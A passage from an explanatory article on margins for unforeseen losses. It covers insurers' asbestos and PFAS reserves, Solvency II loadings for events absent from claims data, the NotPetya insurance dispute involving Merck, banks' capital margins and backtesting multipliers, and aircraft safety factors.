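A reserve can last much longer than the ratio implies if payments decline. A reserve of $14.5 billion would cover every future claim, with no additions, if payments fell by about 11 percent each year from their 2024 level. But payments rose by 12 percent in 2024, which was the main reason the ratio fell from about 9.3 a year earlier. The reserve shrank by only 2.2 percent.

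The ratio is even less reliable for a single insurer. An insurer that holds $500 million in reserve and normally pays $50 million a year has a ratio of ten. If it pays an extra $50 million to settle with one manufacturer, and had already reserved for that settlement, its ratio drops to 4.5, although its finances are no worse than expected. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the reserve is adequate either. In 2001 Equitas paid out 5 percent of its asbestos reserve, a ratio of 20, but had to add £1.7 billion to the reserve that same year.

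### What insurers changed

Insurers limited or stopped cover for asbestos and pollution in new policies decades ago, as Sochurek points out, and some moved to claims-made policies. Neither step reduced insurers' liabilities under policies they had already sold. Sochurek attributes the failures of two US insurers, Bedivere in 2021 and Arrowood in 2023, to old asbestos and environmental liabilities.

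US insurers also now disclose asbestos and environmental losses in a separate note to their annual statements, and AM Best has figures from these notes going back to 1991. Outsiders can therefore see when a company's asbestos reserve looks too small, but insurers add no such note for a new cause of loss until someone notices it.

Some insurers look for the next asbestos before claims arrive. Equitas told its Names in 2001 that it had found no previously unknown health hazard that year that could create a material liability, and that it was still tracking known ones such as tobacco, which it did not expect to cost much. Since Equitas sold no new policies, spotting a hazard early could help it set reserves but not avoid the risk. An insurer still selling cover can also raise its price or exclude the hazard. The disaster scenarios that Lloyd's made compulsory in 1995, beginning with major offshore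 complexes, were designed to show how much a syndicate could lose in one disaster, not to detect a disease that develops slowly.

Insurers also paid companies better able to bear the uncertainty to take on their asbestos liabilities. Berkshire Hathaway holds 12.3 percent of US insurers' asbestos and environmental reserves, more than any other group. It can invest the money it receives for years before it has to pay the claims, which makes such liabilities attractive if the price is high enough. The company taking on the liabilities still has to judge how far the estimates might be wrong, and the original insurer depends on that company's survival.

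### PFAS and talc

Lawsuits over talc contaminated with asbestos and over PFAS test how much these changes help. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam.

Talc is the easier case for insurers to recognise because the harmful substance and its diseases are already familiar. But the claimants and defendants are different, so an insurer that knows the medical facts could still reserve too little. A projection based on shipyard and insulation workers leaves out people who used talcum powder at home, and a list of asbestos manufacturers may leave out the company that sold the powder.

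An exclusion that names only asbestos does not protect insurers against PFAS claims. Most US general liability policies are still occurrence policies, so insurers may have to pay claims on those they sold before they took notice of PFAS, if courts decide that the wording covers the harm. Insurers can exclude PFAS from new policies, as they did with asbestos, but that does not change the policies they have already sold.

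AM Best's estimates do not yet reflect a large new loss from PFAS or talc. Sochurek observes that AM Best had not changed its figures since its year-end 2020 study, despite the lawsuits over both. AM Best kept the same figures again on the 2024 data. Insurers' environmental losses fell by 23 percent in 2024, to $0.4 billion. AM Best suggested that these losses could fall faster in future because a 2024 Supreme Court decision made it easier to challenge environmental regulations in court.

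That may mean that insurers will pay relatively little for PFAS, but low booked losses are weak evidence at this stage. In 1994 insurers had booked only a third of the asbestos and environmental losses that AM Best expected, and AM Best's estimate was itself tens of billions of dollars too low.

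## Adding a loading for events absent from the claims data

The EU rule on events not in data (ENID) is based on Article 77 of the Solvency II Directive, *Calculation of technical provisions*, which defines an insurer's best estimate as the probability-weighted average of its future cash flows. That average should include outcomes no insurer has yet experienced, and the amount they add to the estimate is called an ENID loading.

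Suppose an insurer's records suggest $100 million of claims, and there is a 1 percent chance that a cause missing from the records will add another $500 million. The average is then $105 million, so the loading is $5 million. The loading corrects an estimate that would otherwise be too low, rather than adding a safety margin on top of the average. European supervisors drew the same distinction in 2009, in advice quoted in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*. They told actuaries to use judgement to allow for circumstances missing from the history, such as new latent claims, but said that allowing for uncertainty did not mean adding further margins.

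### The rule in force in the UK

The UK kept the European definition after it left the EU, in *Technical Provisions*, a part of the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England body that supervises insurers. Another part, *Technical Provisions Further Requirements*, took effect on 31 December 2024 under Solvency UK, the UK's version of the regime. It requires insurers to take account of "all uncertainties" in their cash flows, explicitly or implicitly, and to allow for expected legal, medical and technological changes.

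In April 2014 the Prudential Regulation Authority explained in *Solvency II* how it would apply the definition. Many insurers projected their reserves from historical data, which the regulator thought unlikely to be enough on its own. It also warned that "applying a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method", and the guidance in force in 2026 keeps that sentence word for word. An actuary who deletes a freak loss from the data, like the loss of 20 in the chain ladder example, must add an allowance in its place unless the insurer has shown that nothing similar could happen again.

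The regulator does not prescribe a method. Insurers must be able to justify each assumption and identify the circumstances in which it would be false. They must also compare their estimates regularly with experience and correct any systematic error. That comparison does little to test an ENID loading, because an insurer that holds too little for a once-in-a-century event will usually see no error for decades.

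### A balancing amount

*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, a paper by a UK actuaries' working party, proposes defining ENID as a "balancing amount", meaning whatever an insurer must add to its existing best estimate to allow for all possible outcomes. The loading therefore depends on what the insurer has already counted. If two insurers face the same court case, which could raise the cost of their claims, and only one has included it in its ordinary estimate, the other needs a larger loading, although both owe the same amount.

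An outsider therefore can't judge a loading by its size alone, since 1 percent may be ample for one insurer and 5 percent too little for another. The working party knew of no reliable benchmarks in 2015, and Lloyd's had said nobody should use the figures in its guidance as benchmarks.

A loading can also, in principle, be negative. A court may rule in the insurer's favour, or a new way of handling claims may cut their cost, and the average should include these outcomes too. In practice, most of the discussion is about losses.

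### Lists, history and judgement

An insurer can set the loading by listing scenarios. Its underwriters, claims managers and actuaries together consider what could change the cost of its policies, and give each possibility a probability and a cost. In an invented example, they see a 1 in 10 chance of a court ruling that costs $20 million, a 1 in 100 chance that a product turns out to cause a disease, at a cost of $300 million, and a 1 in 5 chance that a new claims process saves $5 million. They multiply each amount by its probability and add the results, counting the saving as negative, so the loading is 2 + 3 − 1, or $4 million.

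Lloyd's guidance of March 2011 listed possible events, including nanotechnology, genetically modified crops, the artificial sweetener aspartame, a step change in court rulings, meteor strikes and a tsunami hitting Florida. Lloyd's warned that the list was not exhaustive, and it omitted cyberattacks and pandemics. One entry, "not fully understanding exposures", came close to describing the trouble cyberattacks would cause in 2017, but an actuary could hardly have estimated its probability.

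Lloyd's thought it almost impossible to assign realistic probabilities and costs to such events, and noted that no list could cover every outcome. Anything on the list is no longer an unknown hazard. The working party still favoured the exercise because it makes people from different departments question one another's assumptions and provides a check on loadings calculated in other ways.

Insurers can also start from past events, without having to name the next one. Lloyd's suggested counting the latent hazards of the past 30 or 40 years, such as asbestos, pollution and silicone implants, and measuring how much they added to reserves. If an insurer found three in 30 years, each costing 20 percent of its average reserves, the loading would be 3/30 × 20, or 2 percent. Like the margin ratio for spacecraft, this method uses past surprises to estimate future ones, and the next latent hazard may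 be nothing like asbestos in cost or frequency.

Some actuaries instead choose a percentage by judgement, or make their ordinary assumptions a little more cautious. In 2011 Lloyd's described the second practice as the most common, but said the need for transparency would usually rule it out. An allowance hidden in other assumptions is hard to challenge, and a later actuary may remove it without realising what it was for.

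### The truncated distribution

Lloyd's encouraged estimating the missing losses from the spread of the recorded ones, and used this method for its own market-wide estimate. The actuary assumes that the records omit all outcomes worse than some cut-off. Adding these outcomes back raises the average.

The calculation needs a shape for the losses. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It has a long tail of large losses, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determines how long. If the records reach only the 98th percentile, the uplift is:

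uplift = 0.98 ÷ Φ(2.054 − σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and it reaches 98 percent at x = 2.054. For a lognormal loss, Φ(2.054 − σ) is the share of the expected cost that comes from outcomes below the cut-off.

With σ = 1, that share is 85.4 percent. The recorded outcomes therefore have 98 percent of the probability but only 85.4 percent of the cost, so their average is 0.854 ÷ 0.98, or about 87 percent, of the true average. To correct for this, the actuary multiplies by 1.148, a loading of about 15 percent. With σ = 0.5, the share is 94 percent and the loading is about 4 percent. On a reserve of $100 million, the two loadings differ by more than $10 million.

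The cut-off matters as much. The same formula gives these loadings for other cut-offs:

| Outcomes missing from the records | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 20 | 8.7% | 28% |
| Worst 1 in 50 | 4.3% | 15% |
| Worst 1 in 200 | 1.4% | 5.6% |

The actuary also has to estimate σ from records that lack the largest losses, which makes σ look smaller than it is. If the true σ is 1 and the worst 2 percent of outcomes are missing, the usual shortcut gives a σ of about 0.8 and a loading of 9.6 percent instead of 14.8 percent. Kirk and Krvavych derived the formula in *‘ENID Loading’* (2016) and found that this shortcut could understate the loading by at least a quarter for the more volatile reserves. Another version of the formula in use leaves out the 0.98 and can make the loading several times too large.

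Kirk helped to write the Lloyd's guidance, and his account of its origins shows how much the loading depended on judgement. He recalled thinking that the method had to be simple and that "surely it can't be a big number". The first results from market data were loadings of 3 to 5 percent. But the guidance had suggested treating events up to the 1-in-200 level as foreseeable, and Kirk and Krvavych calculated that a lognormal reserve of ordinary volatility would then need a loading of less than 0.75 percent. For a typical reserve to need 3 percent, an actuary would have to assume that the insurer could foresee events only up to the 1-in-12 level, or up to 1 in 8 for a loading of 5 percent.

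They still concluded that the original estimates were sensible. That may be right, since many claims tables cover only about ten years. But an actuary who expects a loading of 3 percent can always find a cut-off that produces it. The working party noted that there is usually very little evidence for choosing a particular cut-off.

Kirk and Krvavych also developed a version that does not depend on the lognormal shape. For a fairly volatile reserve with a 1-in-20 cut-off, the loading ranged from 4.4 percent for the least lopsided shape they tabulated to 5.6 percent for the most lopsided. With a 1-in-100 cut-off, it ranged only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent across the shapes. Within that table, the cut-off mattered much more than the shape.

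However, all these curves extend the pattern of the insurer's past claims. That is reasonable if the missing event is a bigger version of a familiar one, such as a worse storm, but much less reasonable if it has a new cause, such as asbestos.

### Why capital has to pay for the event

Even a perfectly accurate loading would not pay for the event it allows for. In the first example, the insurer added $5 million for a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million. If the event happens, claims come to $600 million against a reserve of $105 million, leaving the insurer $495 million short. Because the loading corrects only the estimate of average claims, the insurer can stay solvent in such a year only if it has enough capital or reinsurance to cover the shortfall.

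The UK regulator therefore applies the idea of ENID to capital as well. Insurers that use their own models to calculate capital should not assume that historical data cover all the risks. Recent liability data, for example, may contain few catastrophes like asbestos, in which one cause produces claims on many policies. A model built on such data would treat the policies as more independent than they are and so underestimate the capital needed. The working party warned that an error in the reserves can also cause an error in the capital, because insurers calculate capital partly from their reserves.

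### NotPetya and the Merck case

Cyberattacks gave insurers a modern test of these allowances. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine, eventually reaching at least 64 countries. Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government, and hidden the malware in the program's updates. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the US drug company Merck received it through a server in Ukraine. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, and Merck said that it had disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) puts the loss at $1.4 billion.

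Merck claimed on 26 "all risks" property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. Such a policy covers every cause of loss that it does not exclude, so the insurer bears the losses from any hazard that nobody thought to name.

Insurers call cyber cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes cyberattacks. An insurer may have to pay under a factory's fire policy if hackers make a furnace overheat, although nobody considered hackers when setting the price. Merck's policies expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage and covered losses from malicious acts against its computers, so they were not silent in quite this sense. But their war exclusion, which applied to damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, did not mention cyberattacks.

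The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very probably launched the attack. Most of the insurers refused to pay, arguing that "hostile" covered any act in which a government showed ill will. The trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021. The hazard was known but underappreciated. Both sides had been aware that cyberattacks, some of them by states, were becoming more common, yet the insurers had not changed the wording.

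In May 2023, when eight insurers were still contesting about $700 million, the appeal court upheld the decision. It held that the exclusion required military action, that courts must read exclusions narrowly, and that the insurers had not proved this one applied. The court did not decide who had launched the attack and declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case, but the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument. The terms were confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Insurers elsewhere therefore have no top-court ruling on whether old war exclusions cover cyberattacks.

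### Stating the cover and excluding attacks by states

Lloyd's had already begun to remove silent cover in 2020, when it started phasing in a requirement that every policy specify whether it covers cyber risks (Insurance Journal, *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks*, 2022). An insurer that states the cover can charge for it and count how much it has sold. But, like an asbestos exclusion, the reform deals only with a hazard that somebody has already identified.

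In August 2022 Lloyd's went further and required exclusions in standalone cyber policies. Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks* explains that policies starting on or after 31 March 2023 had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Lloyd's was worried that one attack could spread to so many customers that the losses would greatly exceed what the insurance market could absorb, a problem that no loading on the best estimate would solve.

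The exclusion still leaves room for a dispute like Merck's. For an attack such as NotPetya, an insurer would have to show that a state was behind the attack and that the attack significantly impaired a state, and both questions could take years to settle. If criminals released equally destructive malware for money, the exclusion would not apply, and the insurer would face the same accumulation of claims. If the exclusion applies, customers bear the losses unless a government provides a backstop.

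DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some Lloyd's syndicates considered the restrictions uncompetitive because not all insurers outside Lloyd's had to follow them. Lloyd's updated the requirements in May 2024 in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), and still regarded state-backed attacks as a potential systemic risk.

### Limiting how much one event can cost

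An insurer can also limit its accumulation, the most it could have to pay for a single event. Suppose it sells cyber insurance to 1,000 companies, each with a limit of $5 million, and expects 1 percent of them to claim the full limit in a normal year, for a total of $50 million. If 600 of the companies depend on one cloud provider and that provider fails, the insurer could owe $3 billion. With an accumulation limit of $500 million for any one provider, the insurer would stop at 100 policies for that provider's customers.

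Such a limit works only if the insurer knows what its customers have in common. M.E.Doc was little known outside Ukraine, and an insurer of a New Jersey drug company would have had little reason to track it. Even a count of M.E.Doc users would have understated the exposure, because NotPetya spread through Merck's own network to machines in other countries. An insurer can cap its total cyber cover without finding the common weakness in advance, but it has to count every policy that might pay for a cyberattack, including property policies like Merck's.

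## Adding capital for errors in banks' risk models

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, if their regulator approves. For loans, this method is called the internal ratings-based approach. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year and the share of the loan it would lose in a default, known as the loss given default. It then puts both estimates into a formula set by regulators.

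Suppose a bank has $1 billion of mortgages, with a default probability of 1 percent and a loss given default of 20 percent. It expects to lose $2 million a year. To find its capital, it calculates the default rate in a year so bad that only 1 year in 1,000 would be worse:

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) ÷ √(1 − R)]

PD is the default probability, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ used for ENID loadings. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and the rules set it at 0.15 for mortgages. The result is 11 percent. The bank would lose $22 million in such a year, so it needs $20 million of capital beyond the $2 million it expects to lose.

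That protection depends on the 1 percent estimate being accurate. If the true default probability is 2 percent, losses will exceed $22 million in about 1 year in 120. Regulators therefore require extra capital in case the bank's estimates are wrong.

### The margin of conservatism

In the EU this addition is called the margin of conservatism. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), from the European Banking Authority, tell a bank to begin by listing the deficiencies in its estimate and correcting those it can. A correction may raise or lower the figure, and the result is the "best estimate". The bank then adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains, in three categories:

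- **Category A** covers identified flaws in data and methods, such as missing default dates or the use of another lender's records.
- **Category B** covers changes that make past data a poorer guide, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law.
- **Category C** covers general estimation error, the chance variation in any estimate based on a limited sample.

Suppose the mortgage bank's records show a default rate of 0.9 percent, but its old computer system missed some defaults. Correcting for these raises the best estimate to 1 percent. The bank is unsure how many defaults the system missed, and it has recently begun lending to people with smaller deposits.

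| Component | Percent |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.00 |
| Category A: uncertainty about the missed defaults | 0.05 |
| Category B: looser lending standards | 0.15 |
| Category C: general estimation error | 0.10 |
| Default probability used for capital | 1.30 |

The capital requirement rises from $20 million to about $24 million. The bank would go through the same steps for its loss given default.

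Category C is the most statistical part, but banks still have to choose a method. If the 1 percent comes from 10,000 borrowers followed for a year, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000), or 0.10 percentage points. But defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank might instead treat each year as one observation. With ten yearly rates that average 1 percent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.5 ÷ √10, or 0.16 points. Another bank might add two standard errors instead of one.

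The EBA (2026) acknowledged in February that banks' methods for category C varied widely, which made their results hard to compare. It is considering a standard method for C and an optional, simpler one for A and B. It also noted that current methods can give odd or excessive results where defaults are rare. For example, if a bank has tracked 100 large companies for ten years without a default, its records are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a default probability as high as 0.3 percent a year. Because the observed default rate is zero, a cautious bank's whole estimate would come from the margin.

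Banks can reduce the margins for A and B, and eventually remove them, once they have fixed the underlying problems. Only the margin for C must always be above zero, even if the bank has found nothing wrong, but it does not allow for unknown hazards. Suppose brokers had faked the incomes on thousands of the mortgages and nobody at the bank knew. The bank would have no deficiency to list under A or B, and its figure for C would reflect only the chance variation in its past data. If defaults rose to 3 percent, the margin of 0.3 points would cover less than a sixth of the increase.

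*The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper, proposes a correction for estimation error. With it, defaults would exceed the formula's bad-year rate only as often as regulators intended. The correction would address the problem of small samples, but a bank would still need past loans that resemble its present ones.

### The multiplier on trading losses

Nobody can check a 1-in-1,000-year estimate against a bank's own record. Estimates of trading losses are easier to check because they use a daily threshold, called value-at-risk, that losses should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. That is about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, or roughly a year.

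The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, tied capital to this count in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). To set its capital, a bank had to multiply its value-at-risk, scaled up to ten days, by at least 3. If losses exceeded the daily limit five or more times in 250 days, the multiplier rose, to a maximum of 4. Acadifi's *How does VaR backtesting work under Basel* describes this original scale, and the current standard is on the website of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.

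| Exceedances in 250 days | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers are about half the old ones because they apply to a harsher measure, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes during a period of market stress. The largest penalty still raises the multiplier by one third.

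The multipliers between 3 and 4 are calculated to correct for a limit that is too low. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2 percent. If losses follow a bell curve, a limit exceeded 2 percent of the time is 2.05 standard deviations from the average, while the intended 1 percent limit is 2.33 standard deviations away. The bank's limit is therefore too low by a factor of 1.13, and 3 × 1.13 gives the multiplier of 3.4.

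Counting exceedances is an imprecise test of a model. An accurate model will have five or more in about 11 percent of years by chance. A model whose limit is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2 percent of days, will still have four or fewer in 44 percent of years. The rules therefore include a middle zone, from five to nine exceedances, in which the model could be either accurate or inaccurate. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the text, encourages banks in that zone to present more information about their models before the supervisor acts. Ten or more exceedances leave little doubt that the model is inaccurate, since an accurate one would produce that many in only about 1 year in 4,000.

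Because the multiplier cannot rise above 4, a bank can reduce the capital it needs by understating its value-at-risk. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value-at-risk is $40 million, so that it needs $120 million of capital at a multiplier of 3. If it reports $20 million instead, its losses will exceed the daily limit about 30 times a year and its multiplier will rise to 4, but it will need only $80 million. The supervisor could withdraw approval for such a poor model, but smaller understatements are harder to prove. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, argued that most methods of the time understated value-at-risk, and that the rules might encourage banks to understate it as much as possible. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) found that banks could still easily underreport it without breaking the rules.

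### Why the factor was three

The committee had already chosen a factor of 3 when Gerhard Stahl, a German banking supervisor, offered a mathematical argument for it in 1997. His argument uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the probability of a result at least k standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is at most 1/k².

If gains and losses are symmetric, at most half of that probability, or 1/(2k²), is on the loss side. The 99 percent limit is largest when 1/(2k²) equals 0.01, which gives k = √50, or about 7.07 standard deviations. A bank that assumes a bell curve will use 2.33, so the largest possible limit is about three times the bank's.

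So even if the bank assumes the wrong shape for its loss distribution, tripling its value-at-risk will cover the true 99 percent limit. *Risk Measurement with a Safety Belt* points out that the bound is exact for one distribution, a symmetric Pareto, in which extreme losses are far more common than under a bell curve, so the factor of 3 allows for a very bad case.

The answer depends on what the bank can safely assume about the shape. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derived a tighter bound for losses whose distribution has a single peak. Their inequality gives the factor for a single peak in this table, and three older inequalities give the other factors:

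| Assumption about the shape | Standard deviations needed | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 4.3 |
| Symmetric | 7.07 | 3.0 |
| Single peak | 6.59 | 2.8 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.71 | 2.0 |

All four factors allow for a mistake about the shape of the distribution but not about its standard deviation. If a bank calculates the standard deviation from a calm year and markets then become four times as volatile, a factor of 3 will not be enough, even if losses follow a bell curve. The same is true if the bank has left a source of loss out of the model.

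### Risks not in the model

Banks know of some risks that their models omit, often because there is too little price data. UK supervisors call these "risks not in VaR". A bank lists them, estimates a loss for each, and holds extra capital for the total. If it has only monthly prices for an unusual bond, it can estimate a monthly loss and scale it down to ten days. The common shortcut is to multiply the loss by the square root of the ratio of the two periods. A month has about 21 trading days, so a monthly loss of $5 million becomes a ten-day loss of 5 × √(10/21), or about $3.5 million. The shortcut assumes that each day's price change is independent of the last, which is least likely to be true in a crisis.

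Newer Basel rules make part of this automatic. If a bank cannot show enough real prices for a risk factor over the past year, it must calculate capital for that factor separately, using a stress scenario. The lack of data triggers the capital charge, so nobody has to argue that the factor is dangerous, but someone must already have identified the factor.

### How well the models have done

The worst test of the trading models came in 2007 and 2008, when banks around the world suffered large trading losses. Deutsche Bank reported 35 exceedances for 2008, against the two or three it expected. The multiplier was little help because it depends on the past year's exceedances, so it reached its maximum only after the losses, when new capital was hardest to raise.

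One way to measure error in loan models is to have several banks assess the same borrowers. When 32 large banks did this for an exercise that the Basel Committee published in 2013, they broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. The committee calculated that these differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10 percent benchmark. The EBA runs a similar exercise for trading models. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports*, banks' risk measures were closer together in 2024 than in the previous exercise, partly because banks submitted better data.

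Europe's annual review of loan models compares banks' estimates for their own customers, so some of the variation between banks reflects real differences in risk. The EBA (2026) reported in June that supervisors considered almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several types of lending, they judged 10 to 13 percent of estimates too low without justification, while the share that was too high rarely exceeded 5 percent. The unjustified errors therefore tended to reduce the capital banks had to hold.

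The same review contains some evidence that the margins add caution. In every type of lending, banks' estimated default probabilities were on average higher than their borrowers' actual default rates over the past ten years. At the median bank, the default probability for mortgages in the financial accounts, which include no such margin, was 63 percent of the one used for capital. Regulatory minimums and differences in method also contribute to this gap. But banks with similar default histories reported very different probabilities, and the EBA named inconsistent margins as a possible reason. Retail default rates have also risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the estimates.

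Closer agreement between banks' models is welcome, but it is weak evidence that the models are right, because models built on data from the same calm decade can all miss the same hazard.

### Floors that ignore the model

Regulators also set minimums that do not depend on a bank's own estimates. Two of these apply to the whole bank. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of exposures. The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Banks weight their assets by risk before calculating capital, and under the floor, total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

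Suppose a bank has $100 billion of exposures and must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its models give $25 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the standard weights give $50 billion.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 10% × $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × $100 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Output floor | 10% × 72.5% × $50 billion | $3.6 billion |

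The bank must satisfy all three rules, so it needs $3.6 billion. It would still need that much if an error in its models halved their result.

The main argument for floors is that they protect against errors nobody has found. Once a floor applies, a bank also can't reduce its required capital further by understating its risks. The leverage ratio doesn't require regulators to judge which assets are risky, whereas the output floor depends on standard risk weights that may be wrong.

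The main objection is that the leverage ratio treats a government bond and a risky business loan alike. If only the leverage ratio and the models applied to the bank in the example, it would hold $3 billion although its models called for $2.5 billion. It could move $10 billion from loans that need 2 percent capital to loans that need 7 percent, and probably earn more interest, without raising new capital. The output floor leaves less room for this because riskier assets usually have higher standard weights, but a bank can still choose the riskiest assets within each weight.

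Combining the rules limits the damage, since the bank in the example can add risk only until its model-based requirement also reaches $3 billion. The combination is weakest when the models understate the risk of a particular asset, because the bank can then buy a great deal of it before any rule requires more capital. This is a reason to keep and improve the model-based rules, but a floor is still needed, since without one the bank could buy the same asset with even less capital.

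Regulators can also set a minimum for a single estimate. EU banks could not assume an average loss given default below 10 percent on home loans, and the EBA's comparison with their accounts suggests that many would otherwise have assumed less. EU rules in force from 2025 reduce that minimum to 5 percent.

### US rules in 2026

The United States has not yet finished its version of the latest Basel standards. A 2023 proposal would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent, and a revised plan in 2024 would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9 percent. In March 2026 regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with three new ones, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed expected to finalise the rules shortly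 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The Federal Reserve says the new proposals would use a single set of calculations for risk-based capital. Regulators have also revised the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks to make it a backstop to the risk-based rules again.

US regulators have loosened their guidance on how banks should manage errors in models of all kinds. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance with a new version, which the FDIC, one of the three, expects to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance,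 rescind previous* (2026). The guidance covers some AI models but not generative or agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

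## Choosing a safety factor for a structure or an aircraft

Aircraft designers multiply the greatest load they expect by 1.5, a practice US military designers began in the 1930s. Under the current Basel rules, a bank multiplies its measure of trading risk by at least 1.5. Unlike a bank, an aircraft maker can check the result by loading a wing on the ground before anyone flies.

### From expected load to test

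A designer starts from the limit load, the greatest load expected in service. Suppose the limit load for a wing fitting is 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The designer multiplies this by a safety factor of 1.5 to get an "ultimate load" of 150 kilonewtons, then makes the fitting strong enough to carry at least that, assuming a metal strength that nearly all samples exceed. If the finished design can carry 165 kilonewtons, it has a further margin of 165 ÷ 150 − 1, or 10 percent.

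The manufacturer then has to show that the structure is strong enough, often by testing it. The US rule for small aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) required a structure to bear the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

*Strength and deformation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the rule for airliners, also sets a factor of 1.5. Other factors in this table come from *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review by Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), and from *Mechanical Specification*, by the US national laboratory Sandia.

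| Part | Factor |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle external tank, under highly predictable loads | 1.25 |
| Metal spacecraft structure, NASA standard | 1.4 |
| Airliner structure | 1.5 |
| Metal parts, tested / untested (Sandia) | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Bonded joints, tested / untested (Sandia) | 1.73 / 2.30 |
| Hydraulic and pneumatic lines on Apollo | 4.0 |

Designers use lower factors where they know the loads well and higher ones where nobody will test the part. Weight also limits the factor. Roebling could give his bridge cables a factor of six, but an aircraft built with that factor would probably be too heavy to be useful.

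### Where 1.5 came from

In the early 1920s, US aircraft designers nominally used a safety factor of 2. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) traces the factor of 1.5 to US Air Corps requirements of 1930, which at first applied it only to tail loads. It became a formal design requirement in 1934, and by then engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

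Raju and colleagues give another explanation, that engineers settled on 1.5 because the common aluminium alloy of 1932 broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject this explanation, and their table of 1940 data gives a ratio of 1.72 for ordinary sheets of that alloy. In both accounts, nobody calculated 1.5 from an acceptable chance of failure.

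Air Force engineers first proposed NASA's safety factor of 1.4 for a single rocket, the booster for the X-20 spaceplane. They paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. NASA made 1.4 the minimum across the agency in a 1996 standard, and *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) is a revalidated version of that standard.

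Using a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 saves about 4 percent of an aircraft's structural weight, according to Zipay and colleagues. Their simple estimate of the added risk assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every part has exactly the required strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, the chance of a load that breaks the structure rises from about 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 75,000. NASA added other safeguards to compensate, such as updating the Shuttle's ascent software on launch day to limit the loads.

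The use of a factor of 2 for untested parts spread in a similar way. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers agreed to accept it in place of new tests for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed testing. Other teams then treated it as a general substitute for testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for misunderstanding how loads travel through a structure.

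### How one factor can give different levels of safety
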